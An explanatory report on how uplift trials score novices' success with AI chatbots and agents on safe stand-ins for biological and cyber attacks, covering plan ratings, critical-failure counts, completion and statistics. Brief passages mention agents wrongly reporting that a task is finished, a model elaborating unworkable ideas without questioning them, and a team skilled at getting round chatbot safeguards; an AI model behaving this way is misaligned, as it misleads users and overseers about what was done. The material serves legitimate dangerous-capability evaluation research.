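# Measuring success when novices direct AI agents in uplift trials

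## Uplift trials, AI agents and three ways to score success

An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance at a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. One arm gets the AI system, another works without it, and everyone attempts the same task within the same time limit. Uplift is the improvement that access to the AI causes, relative to the arm without it.

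Medicine has tested drugs this way for decades. AI researchers have used the method to study everyday questions, such as whether coding assistants make programmers faster. Governments and AI developers are particularly interested in whether a novice, someone with little or no training in the field, could misuse an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or do laboratory work that could lead to a biological weapon. Trials of misuse replace the dangerous task with a safe stand-in. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 studies with researchers who had run uplift trials. Seven of the studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse.

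Many published misuse trials gave people a chatbot, which answers in text and leaves every action to the user, and then scored written work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, noted that public studies with human participants had largely covered planning on paper and looking up information. Newer AI systems work as agents, which take actions themselves over many steps. When a novice directs an agent, researchers have to decide again what to count as success. They can ask experts to rate a written plan, record how far each person got, or count only finished tasks. The same participants with the same AI can show different uplift under each measure.

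The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that one organisation applied it to any gain in human performance, another to help for bad actors, and a third to the improvement of one AI model over an earlier one. The word also presumes a gain, although a trial can find that the AI made no difference or hindered participants.

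### Inside a trial

People differ in skill, patience and familiarity with AI, and those who choose to use AI tools tend to differ from those who do not. Comparing users with non-users would therefore mix the effect of the AI with existing differences between the two groups. Random assignment makes the arms similar in these traits, apart from chance differences.

Control arms in misuse trials commonly keep ordinary internet access, since a real novice would have it too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people attempted five laboratory tasks that together stood in for a virus-engineering workflow. The researchers let the control arm search the web and watch videos but blocked AI systems on the study laptops and on the network. Participants could read discussion forums but not post, and the team cut off email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. The AI arm had the same access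 plus leading models from three developers. Any estimate of uplift depends on what the control arm has, so an AI system that provides a large uplift over a search engine may provide little over last year's AI.

Time limits vary a great deal, which changes what a trial tests. Hong and colleagues gave their participants 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory two attempts at a procedure that takes about three days. One researcher complained to Paskov and colleagues that developers' published summaries often leave it unclear whether people had a day or a week, or whether they sat an exam or planned an operation.

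Each study also sets its own cut-off for "novice". The Los Alamos volunteers had never worked in a laboratory of this kind. Hong and colleagues recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, though half of them studied a biological subject. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cyber trial with 157 participants that separated novices from more technical participants and compared the effect of AI in each group.

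Participants' practice with AI is another variable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, gives provisional advice on this. Most of the experts interviewed for it thought that participants should already know AI tools or receive some training, at least when a trial aims to measure the most an AI system could help someone. Training only the AI arm would spoil the comparison, because the training itself might produce the gain. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving all participants four hours of training before randomizing them.

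Participants will know whether they have an AI system, and those without one may lose motivation or try harder to prove a point. Researchers can still use blinded assessment, in which assessors score each result without knowing who had AI, so their expectations cannot bias the scores. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying data from the material, shuffling its order and choosing graders who have no other part in the study.

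They also ask researchers to name a single primary outcome before the trial begins. An outcome measure is any quantity that researchers record for each participant and compare between arms, and the primary outcome is the one that decides the main result. A team that records a dozen quantities and chooses the main one afterwards will often find something that looks like an effect.

### What an agent changes

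*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt over many steps, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Its examples include creating files and taking actions on the web. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper about AI in social science, distinguishes a chatbot, which takes one query and returns one response, from an agent, which reads and writes files, runs code and carries its work from one stage of a project into the next.

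A beginner might have to put a one-page website on a rented server so that anyone can open it over an encrypted connection. With a chatbot, the beginner asks how to do it and gets a list of commands, then has to find the right window to type them in, log in to the server, notice that the third command failed, work out which part of the error message to paste back, and judge whether the new advice fits. With an agent, the beginner grants access to the server and describes the goal in a sentence. The agent installs the software, edits the settings, finds that a firewall is blocking visitors and fixes it, obtains the security certificate, and loads the page to check that it works. The beginner still has to ask for the right thing and notice if the agent stops early or wrongly reports that it has finished.

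A working website in the chatbot trial shows that the beginner could put advice into practice, but in the agent trial it may show very little about the beginner. The researchers would therefore want to compare it with an agent-alone run, in which the agent gets the task and almost no human help.

The same shift occurred between two recent pieces of work from RAND, a research organisation. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier cyber trial, in which participants had 2025 models as chatbots and eight hours to apply the advice. The team later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that writes the scripts and runs them.

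The boundary is blurrier than these definitions suggest. Most chatbots now keep track of a conversation, and a researcher told Paskov and colleagues that they had noticed publicly available models running code in their own environments. For a trial, the useful test is whether the AI system can act where the task takes place. An agent on a laptop can do nearly all of a cyber task, but it cannot handle a sample at a laboratory bench unless somebody connects it to robots. Without robots, the novice's manual skill still limits the result of laboratory work, even if the agent has done all the computer work.

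### Three kinds of outcome

Suppose researchers run the server task as a trial, with two hours for each beginner.

Researchers could ask every participant to write down how to set up the server, then have experts score the plan against a rubric, a list of criteria with points or pass marks for each. For laboratory protocols written by AI models, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a ten-point feasibility rubric on which any protocol scoring below five lacks at least one essential component. A rubric for novices' plans can work in the same way. This plan score measures whether the written steps are correct and complete. It doesn't measure anything that happens afterwards at the keyboard or the bench, and it can't show whether a participant understood the plan or copied it from a chat window. Romero-Severson and colleagues distinguish knowledge-based uplift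 from "real uplift", the practical ability to carry out the work. They regard the gap between describing a dangerous project and executing it as large, especially for people without expertise. A plan score is thus a surrogate outcome, an easier measure used in place of the one that matters. The substitution is even odder when participants direct an agent, because they may never need a plan.

A stage score measures how far each participant got, which shows where people got stuck. The researchers divide the task into steps: log in to the server, install the software, show the page on the server itself, show it to the outside world, and encrypt the connection. In cyber trials the steps often follow an attack chain, the ordered stages an attacker must complete to reach the goal. Hong and colleagues set both a milestone and a success criterion for each laboratory task, and pointed out that pass-or-fail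 scoring overlooks partial progress, a serious loss when few people finish. A stage score doesn't show whether someone who reached the fourth stage would have managed the fifth, and the stages are seldom equally hard, so an average of "3.2 stages" has no clear meaning. Agents complicate the score further because they may skip a stage by taking a route the researchers did not foresee.

End-to-end completion is a yes-or-no measure of whether the participant carried out the whole task and the result passed a check. Here the check could be whether a browser in another building loads the page securely. This measure comes closest to how people judge work outside a trial. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the standard for modern digital work as end-to-end outcomes "rather than plausibility". But every failure scores the same, whether the beginner lacked only the certificate or never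 logged in. Like a stage score, completion also doesn't measure how much of the work the agent did.

A task that is too hard or too easy can hide uplift under any of these outcomes. A floor effect occurs when scores in every arm are so near the minimum that a difference cannot show, as when almost nobody finishes the task even with AI. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so near the maximum that further improvement cannot show. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise choosing a task that very few people in the control arm can complete, because if most of them succeed, the AI has little room to help. This makes a ceiling effect less likely but a floor effect more likely. They also recommend splitting the task into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one, so that a hard task still yields some information about everybody.

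### Putting a number on the difference

Suppose 40 beginners take part in the server trial, 20 in each arm, and 1 control and 4 AI users finish. Researchers have three common ways to express the gap. The word "risk" in their names comes from medicine, where it usually refers to illness or death, but here it means the share of people who succeed.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 4/20 − 1/20 = 20% − 5% | 15 percentage points |
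| Risk ratio | 20% ÷ 5% | 4 |
| Odds ratio | (4/16) ÷ (1/19) | 4.75 |

The risk difference is the number of extra successes to expect if many more people had the AI, which here is 15 for every hundred. The risk ratio is the success rate in the AI arm divided by the rate in the control arm. In this case, AI users were four times as likely to finish. The odds ratio is the odds of success in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds were 4 to 16 in the AI arm and 1 to 19 in the control arm.

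The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but the two diverge when success is common. If 10 of 20 controls and 16 of 20 AI users had finished, the risk ratio would be 1.6 and the odds ratio 4, so reading the odds ratio as "four times as likely" would greatly overstate the effect. Papers still report odds ratios because many statistical models produce them. Hong and colleagues, for instance, used one to compare the arms' chances of reaching a more advanced step.

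When successes are few, one more can change the risk ratio a lot. A second success in the control arm would halve the ratio from 4 to 2, and with no successes in that arm, the ratio would be undefined. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to report a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, with every estimate. For 4 successes against 1, a standard 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, so the AI could plausibly have halved the success rate or multiplied it by about 33.

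Suppose the same 40 beginners had also written plans, and the experts passed 18 of the 20 from the AI arm and 12 of the 20 from the controls. The risk difference for plans is 30 percentage points, twice the figure for finished servers, but the risk ratio is 1.5, far below the 4 for servers. Kelly and colleagues suggest that authors warn readers that another measure of the same ability may change the size of an effect or even its direction. For example, beginners who hand the server over to an agent could plausibly finish far more often than the controls and still write worse plans, because the controls spent their two hours reading about how servers work.

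## Expert ratings of written plans

Much of the early evidence on whether AI could help people plan a biological attack came from trials in which experts scored written plans. Experts have trouble agreeing on grades for such plans, as examiners do with essays.

### From the prompt to the score

RAND ran an early trial of this kind in 2023, and *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. Teams of three researchers, which RAND called cells, played the attackers. Each cell received a written scenario describing the attackers' aims, target population and resources, and had to write a plan for the attack. Some cells had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot.

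The choice of scenario affected the scores. The experts found one scenario the hardest biologically because anything short of full success counted as failure, and another the easiest because its goals were modest. RAND gave every scenario to cells with and without AI, so an easy prompt could not favour one arm. But one cell without AI used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario, and it scored lowest of the four internet-only cells.

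Materials supplied with the prompt can also shrink the difference between arms. Scale AI had novices work on biology questions and tasks on a computer, and found that those with AI did better than the internet-only group in almost every comparison. One long virology task came with a key reference paper, which Scale AI thought had probably reduced the benefit of AI on that task.

RAND allowed each member of a cell up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Anthropic later gave individual biologists 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. A tight limit probably favours the AI arm, because AI saves people time on reading and drafting. People with several weeks can find much of the same material by themselves. One RAND cell reported that its chatbot "just saves time" and provided nothing that wasn't in the literature.

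Participants submit a written plan at the deadline, and raters score only what it contains. A participant who knew a step but left it out loses the same credit as one who never knew it.

Raters can give a plan one overall score or score many separate items. RAND's raters gave overall scores on a nine-point scale, from 1 for a plan with catastrophic flaws to 9 for a flawless one. Other rubrics list everything the document should contain and assign points to each item, which leaves less to the rater's judgment. However, a sound approach can lose points under an itemised rubric if the designers did not foresee it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that some criteria in an automatically scored genetic-design task could exclude valid solutions and pass others that would not work.

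Of RAND's eight raters, four were biology experts who judged whether the science was feasible, and four were security experts who judged the operation. RAND combined the two marks into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. One cell with AI received 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. A very low mark on one side therefore lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average, which makes sense for an attack that needs both parts to work.

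Blinding raters is harder for prose than for most results because chatbots have recognisable habits of layout and phrasing. Researchers can strip out names and formatting, but they cannot rewrite the text without changing what is being scored. Raters' marks will understate uplift if they recognise AI text and distrust it, and overstate uplift if its polish impresses them. Researchers can at least ask each rater to guess which trial arm each plan came from, and check whether the guesses are more accurate than chance.

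The percentage of plans on which raters agree can be misleading when few plans are good. Suppose two raters each pass 10 plans out of 100 and reach the same verdict on 90. Both passed only five of the same plans. Two raters who each passed 10 plans at random would agree on about 82, because both would fail most plans. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: (90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

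Mouton and colleagues used the Delphi method to deal with disagreement. In this method, experts score alone, discuss their reasons and then score again. For each plan, the expert with the lowest score spoke first and the one with the highest spoke second, before the others added anything new. The eight experts had mostly agreed from the start, and Mouton and colleagues described the changes after discussion as modest. Yet the average score fell by more than 0.5 points over the formal process, more than twice the difference the study found between cells with and without AI. Discussion also makes the final scores less independent, so researchers should calculate agreement between experts from the first round.

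Finally, the researchers summarize the marks so that they can compare the arms. They can average the marks, or set a pass mark and count the plans that reach it. Suppose ten people without AI score 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5 on a ten-point scale, and ten people with AI score 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average is 25% higher with AI (4.5 rather than 3.6), but with a pass mark of 5, five times as many people pass (five rather than one). The apparent size of the AI's effect therefore depends on which method the researchers choose.

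### Trials of chatbots, 2023 to 2025

RAND's study had 15 cells, 12 of which made up the main comparison. For each of the four scenarios, one cell had only the internet and two also had a chatbot, with a different summer 2023 model in each. The cells without AI averaged 3.52 on the nine-point viability scale and those with AI averaged 3.30, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). None of the plans reached the band that RAND labelled satisfactory.

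This result is only weak evidence that the chatbots had no effect. Forty-five people took part, but each cell wrote one plan, so the main comparison was between eight plans and four. RAND estimated that the study could have detected a difference of about one point, and that confirming a difference of 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times as large. One of the two models also refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. The trial therefore measured the chatbots with their safeguards in place, and a more compliant model might have helped more.

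RAND's remaining three cells suggest how much the choice of participants matters. Two of the three had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, so they were the closest to novices in the study. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of any cell. Both had a chatbot, and RAND included no similar cell without one, so we cannot tell from their scores whether AI helped or hindered them.

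The other additional cell consisted of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, and it scored 5.24, the highest of the 15. Walsh (2024) pointed out that this was almost double the average of the corresponding cells. But only four experts scored the plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other marks. Mouton and colleagues attributed the result mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature, and concluded that a team's make-up probably mattered more than whether it had AI.

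OpenAI published a larger study a few days after RAND's. A forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, quotes the design. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4, its leading model at the time. They wrote answers to tasks that covered the whole process of creating a biological threat. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) reports that raters marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long participants took and how hard they found the tasks.

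OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. The forum post's title makes the stronger claim of "no effect", but GPT-4 may have given a small benefit that 100 participants were too few to confirm.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on average as those without AI, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

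These figures are ratios of average marks, so they depend on how many easy points the rubric contains. If one arm averages 20 points out of 100 and the other 50, the ratio is 2.5. If the rubric had 20 more points that everybody earned, for instance for listing standard equipment, the averages would be 40 and 70 and the ratio would fall to 1.75, although nobody's knowledge had changed. A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't mean the plan is 2.53 times as likely to work.

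The UK AI Security Institute found that novices with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as novices without it. A protocol counted as feasible if it reached a pass mark. On the Institute's ten-point rubric, every protocol that scores below five lacks something essential. If the Institute also set the pass mark for its novices at five, some of them may have passed by adding a single missing component. That could be a real achievement, since a protocol without that component would fail. But the Institute's figure is a ratio of pass rates, while Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of average marks, so comparing the two can't show which AI system helped people more.

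### Counting fatal errors

Average marks can also mislead because one bad stage can ruin a twenty-stage experiment, however good the others are. Anthropic's virology protocol trial, designed by Deloitte, addresses this by recording critical failures alongside the ordinary score.

The participants, biologists with doctorates but no experience in biological weapons or defence, had to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a particular virus. Graders marked the protocols against a 96-point rubric and also checked 18 critical points, where any error would guarantee that the whole procedure failed. A protocol could score 90 on the rubric and still be useless because of one critical error, while another that scored 60 might be vague and badly organised but contain no error that would stop a capable reader. An average score would rank the useless protocol well above the other.

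Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both measures for groups that used three different models.

| Claude model | Days allowed | Average score (maximum 1) | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the average score barely changed, but the typical protocol had almost two fewer critical failures, so the scores alone miss most of the improvement. Neither measure can correct for differences in how long users had to work. Users of Opus 4.6, the newest of the three models, did worse than users of Opus 4.5, and across all three models, users who were given more days did better. Anthropic acknowledged that the unequal conditions might explain some of the differences.

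Evaluators still need a threshold for the average number of critical failures. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 per protocol, a quarter of the 18, would be an important sign of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, or a tenth. If all 18 points were equally hard and errors at each were independent, a group that failed a quarter of them would produce a protocol with no critical failures about 0.6% of the time (0.75 to the 18th power). A group that failed a tenth would do so about 15% of the time. Both percentages would be higher if errors cluster, as they probably do in real protocols, because someone who misunderstands one stage is likely to get related stages wrong too. Even so, a group would have met the old threshold while nearly all its protocols were still unworkable.

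Anthropic repeated the trial with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose 12 users averaged 4.3 critical failures. That would have met the original threshold but was more than double the new one. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, lists an average of 11.6 for the internet-only group, but its numbers may be approximate, since it also gives 6.5 for Opus 4.6 where Anthropic printed 6.6. Anthropic described the Mythos Preview group's protocols as significantly better than those of the internet-only group, which had only six members.

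Nobody in the trial wrote a complete protocol. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 groups each had two critical failures. If Anthropic had counted only protocols without critical failures, every arm would have scored zero, and this floor effect would have hidden a large improvement. Anthropic found the same pattern in its creative biology trial with Opus 4.6, which gave 20 molecular biologists up to 20 hours to devise new biological workflows. Those with AI scored roughly twice as high as those without, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

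A summary of the Mythos Preview tests, *Section 2*, reports that average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". In the original card, Anthropic used "agentic" for five runs in which the model wrote the protocol by itself with extra tools, to see whether human participants had failed to get the best out of it. The gap between 0.27 and 0.68 therefore compares people who had no AI with a model working alone, and doesn't measure the uplift people got from an agent.

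The five agent-alone protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those from the human group using the same model, and all five scored at or above that group's median. That group's participants had doctorates in biology, but their involvement did little to improve the average quality of the protocols.

Anthropic's later cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 list no further round of the virology trial. For Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic had five teams write catastrophic scenarios. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced AI user. Scrutiny revealed a critical gap in every plan. A small chemistry trial did have a comparison group, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet.

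For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to work with the model on a scenario and then rate its uplift directly, on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings are opinions about how much the model helped, and no comparison group worked without it. The ratings can also vary widely. Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and another gave it a 0.

### When the agent writes the plan

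A participant using a 2023 chatbot had to assemble a plan from many answers, and some of their own judgment went into it. An agent can search the literature, draft the plan, check it against the instructions and return a finished file. Experts can rate that file as before, but researchers may no longer learn much from the rating about the person who submitted it.

Expert ratings of a written plan may partly reflect the agent's writing style. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on its own with a long virology task, the model scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of Mythos Preview and the 0.82 of another earlier model. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that often left out small steps that earned points on the rubric, and did not consider it a real loss of ability. Similarly, in an uplift trial, if an agent writes longer and more thorough documents than its predecessor, its users may score higher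 even if the underlying science is no better. Raters could reduce this problem by giving no credit for routine detail, but sometimes novices need that detail most.

A novice may also produce a good document without understanding it. The best evidence on this comes from an exercise with Mythos 5.1 in which Anthropic paired five biologists with AI experts and asked for a strategy to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Anthropic interprets this as showing that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise, at least for this task. That may be true of the documents, but ratings that don't distinguish specialists' plans from generalists' also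 give little information about what either group would do if a plan went wrong.

The specialists noticed things that the model missed, including a trade-off between genes that affect connected biological pathways. More generally, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Novices would usually be in the second group. In the scenario trial with Mythos Preview, graders had already found cases where the model developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. An agent that does this can produce a long, orderly plan that could never work, and a novice is unlikely to notice.

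Researchers could measure understanding separately, for example by taking the document away and asking participants to explain it or find a planted error. But that would be a different outcome measure, and it might have little to do with the danger, because someone who can follow instructions, or get an agent to follow them, may not need to understand why they work.

A high rating also doesn't show that anyone could carry out the plan. Mouton and colleagues expected execution to be harder than planning and left it out of their study. Anthropic warned that even a perfect score in the virology trial would leave a large gap between protocol and execution, because the procedure is difficult for experts too. Anthropic also wrote that it could not test Mythos 5's biological designs in practice, so it did not know whether they would work. Expert raters can spot a known mistake, but they may disagree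 about an unfamiliar design, or all be wrong about it.

These problems mostly suggest that a plan score will overstate what a novice can do, but it could also understate it. A critical failure ruins the attempt if somebody follows the protocol exactly as written, but people and agents often correct a plan while they work. On a computer, an agent that makes a mistake may see an error message within seconds and try something else, so it could start with a plan full of mistakes and still get a good result. This makes the written plan an especially poor guide to how such tasks will turn out. In a laboratory, a mistake may take days to show up and use up scarce material, so the original plan matters more.

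### Why researchers still use plan trials

Plan trials have practical advantages that are hard to get from other designs. The virology trial took 16 hours of each participant's time, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offered each participant up to 156 hours of sessions. A developer with a few weeks before a release can run a plan trial but probably not a laboratory trial. Participants in plan trials also need no dangerous materials, and researchers can keep the documents secure, as RAND did by holding its whole exercise on a protected network.

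Written plans can also cover parts of an attack that no ethical experiment could include. In the scenario trial for Mythos 5, the teams reported the most help with delivering and spreading an agent, and less with acquiring and producing it. Researchers can't have volunteers carry out the delivery and spread. A harmless laboratory stand-in can test some of the production work, but not whether AI would help an attacker choose a target or avoid the police. For evidence about those stages, researchers have to rely on plans, simulations or expert opinion.

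Supporters of plan trials can also point out that a poor result may be more informative than a good one. Anthropic uses some tests as "rule-out" evaluations. If participants stay well below the threshold, the company takes this as evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If they pass, it concludes only that the test can no longer rule the capability out. This is a reasonable way to use a plan score when people can't do anything else without a workable plan. If ten motivated biologists with a model that answers every question still write protocols with several fatal errors each, a novice with the same help will probably not do better.

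The argument assumes that participants made a serious attempt with the model at its best. In RAND's main comparison, half of the cells with AI had a chatbot that often refused to answer, and Mouton and colleagues listed their participants' lack of expertise and the design of the exercise among the possible reasons for the null result. Anthropic avoided the refusals by using versions of its models without the usual safeguards. The argument also assumes that the attacker needs a written plan. This is often still true of laboratory work, because a person at the bench has to follow instructions. But when an agent can carry out the task on a computer, a novice may never write or read a plan, so a low plan score does not rule out that the agent would complete the task.

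## Completion of the whole task

The hard part of measuring completion comes before the trial, when researchers decide what counts as finished, how they will verify it, and how long participants may keep trying. Checking whether someone finished looks simpler than marking a plan against a 96-point rubric.

### The finish line

Cyber trials usually end with a flag, a string of characters that the researchers hide inside a computer system. The participant has to break into the system, find the string and submit it. Nobody can guess the string if it is long and random, and a program compares the submission with the original, so no rater has to judge the participant's work. Security professionals call these exercises capture-the-flag challenges, or CTFs, and use them for training and competitions.

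A laboratory task needs an assay, a test that shows whether a sample contains the intended product. An assay takes longer than comparing two strings, and it can detect a trace too small to be useful. Romero-Severson and colleagues advise researchers to derive the success condition from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker's motive, skill and resources. If the imagined attacker only wants to cause a public disturbance, a yes-or-no result after a fixed time may be enough. An attacker with particular targets might need a minimum quantity, so the researchers would measure how much of a harmless substitute each participant made, and a sample that passed under the first threat model could fail under this one.

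Researchers also have to confirm that the task is possible. At Los Alamos, a technician carried out the procedure with the study's own materials before any volunteer tried it. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* gave agents ten challenges that an experienced human tester had already solved. Without this check, if a misconfigured server or a spoiled sample makes everyone fail, the result will look like a floor effect.

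### Time, attempts and computing budget

A participant who uses a chatbot for eight hours does eight hours of work, but an agent can keep working while its user is away, and one user can run several agents at once. Elapsed time therefore no longer measures human effort. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in a study of software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their time measurements were unreliable for developers who used multiple agents simultaneously. A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), instead gave each participant eight hours of active human time. Trials of agents should probably record both active time, which better measures the effort an attack would take, and elapsed time, which shows how soon it could succeed.

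The number of attempts matters more with agents because the same agent can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. On three of the Wiz and Irregular challenges, agents found the flag in 30% to 60% of runs. At 30%, a novice allowed one run would usually fail, but five independent runs would give the novice about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Wiz Research and Irregular counted these challenges as solved because a run cost only about $2 and an attacker can keep trying. In a laboratory, each attempt can take days and use up materials, so a limit of one or two is more realistic.

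Researchers also have to decide how much computing the agent may use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that agents' performance on simulated attacks rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, with no observed plateau. If a trial allows each participant very little computing, most of them may fail at a task that the same agent could finish with more.

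Cost per success accounts for both the budget and the failed attempts. A $2 run that works 40% of the time costs $5 per success on average. Wiz and Irregular used this measure and noted that it excludes other expenses, such as building the agent and paying the person who directs it.

### People who give up

Someone who gives up halfway hasn't completed the task, so the simplest rule is to count dropouts as failures and keep them in their original arm. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their original arm. Leaving dropouts out can hide a real effect.

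Suppose a trial has 20 people in each arm, and six controls and two AI users quit. Seven controls and nine AI users finish the task, which is 35% and 45% of those who started. If the analysis excludes people who quit, the completion rate is 50% in both arms (seven of 14 and nine of 18), and the AI appears to make no difference.

The fairer comparison depends on why people left. If the controls quit because they were stuck, quitting is part of the result, and the AI helped by keeping people going. But if they quit because they were annoyed at having no AI, as they may have, the 10-point gap overstates the uplift, because a determined attacker would not stop over that. Researchers can ask people why they are leaving and report the completion rate both ways.

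Some people drop out before the trial begins. Becker and colleagues saw a significant increase in developers who declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The team thought this probably made its estimate of AI's benefit too low, because the people who stay away may be the ones AI helps most. The team had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. As more people get used to agents, trials of novices may have the same trouble filling a control arm.

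### Ten novices at Los Alamos

In a pilot completion trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues, five volunteers had access to the internet and ChatGPT o1, a chatbot, while five had only the internet. Over about three days, they had to get laboratory bacteria to make a particular harmless protein. The laboratory checked each final sample by mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, and counted any sign of the protein as success.

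Three of the five AI users and one of the five controls completed the task on the first attempt. The arms differed little on the first day, which all five AI users and four controls completed. Most of the failures came on the second day, which three of the five AI users and one of the four remaining controls completed, and all four of these participants then finished the third day.

Participants who failed could try again, and one more in each arm succeeded. That makes four AI users and two controls, but the paper gives the control total as three of five. With five people in each arm, this one-person discrepancy means the gap after two attempts could be either 40 or 20 percentage points.

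The first-attempt gap could also easily be due to chance. If four of the ten volunteers were going to finish with or without AI, random assignment would have put at least three of them in the same arm about 52% of the time.

The completion rates also include volunteers who had help. When volunteers said they were stuck, an expert offered help, for instance with writing another prompt, so that everyone would get as far as possible. This gave the researchers more to observe, but it makes the completion rates a poor measure of what novices could do without an expert. It may also have narrowed the gap between the arms by helping controls finish who would otherwise have failed. The researchers concluded that the task had been too easy for the control arm, but warned that the help made this conclusion uncertain.

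Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should collect detailed observations rather than aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. Some of their observations are useful. Volunteers complained that o1's long answers slowed them down, and in an earlier version of the study, a chatbot with video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Pass-or-fail results would never reveal such problems. But a government can't learn from observations of ten people how many more novices would succeed with AI, which is usually what it needs to know.

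### RAND's cyber trial

UK AISI commissioned a much larger trial from RAND, which ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues recruited 157 people of varying skill, all less skilled than expert attackers, and gave half of them access to AI models, which they used as chatbots. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

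The trial had three attack chains of differing difficulty. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Each chain contained a series of questions, and the main outcome was whether a participant reached the end.

RAND found generally insignificant uplift in completion at every skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Because of this floor effect, the trial could not show whether AI would have made a difference on somewhat easier versions of those chains. The result is still evidence about the risk at the time, because it shows that few people could complete the harder chains in eight hours even with the chatbots of 2025. If none of 40 people with AI finish a task, for example, the true success rate for similar people is probably below about 7%.

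On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. RAND described this as limited evidence that AI helps novices more, and said it may be an example of skill-levelling, which other studies have also found. When AI supplies knowledge that stronger participants already have, weaker ones gain more from it. A ceiling effect could also explain the difference, since many technical participants may have been able to finish the easiest chain without AI. Hardly anyone at either level finished the harder chains, so those results can't show which explanation is right.

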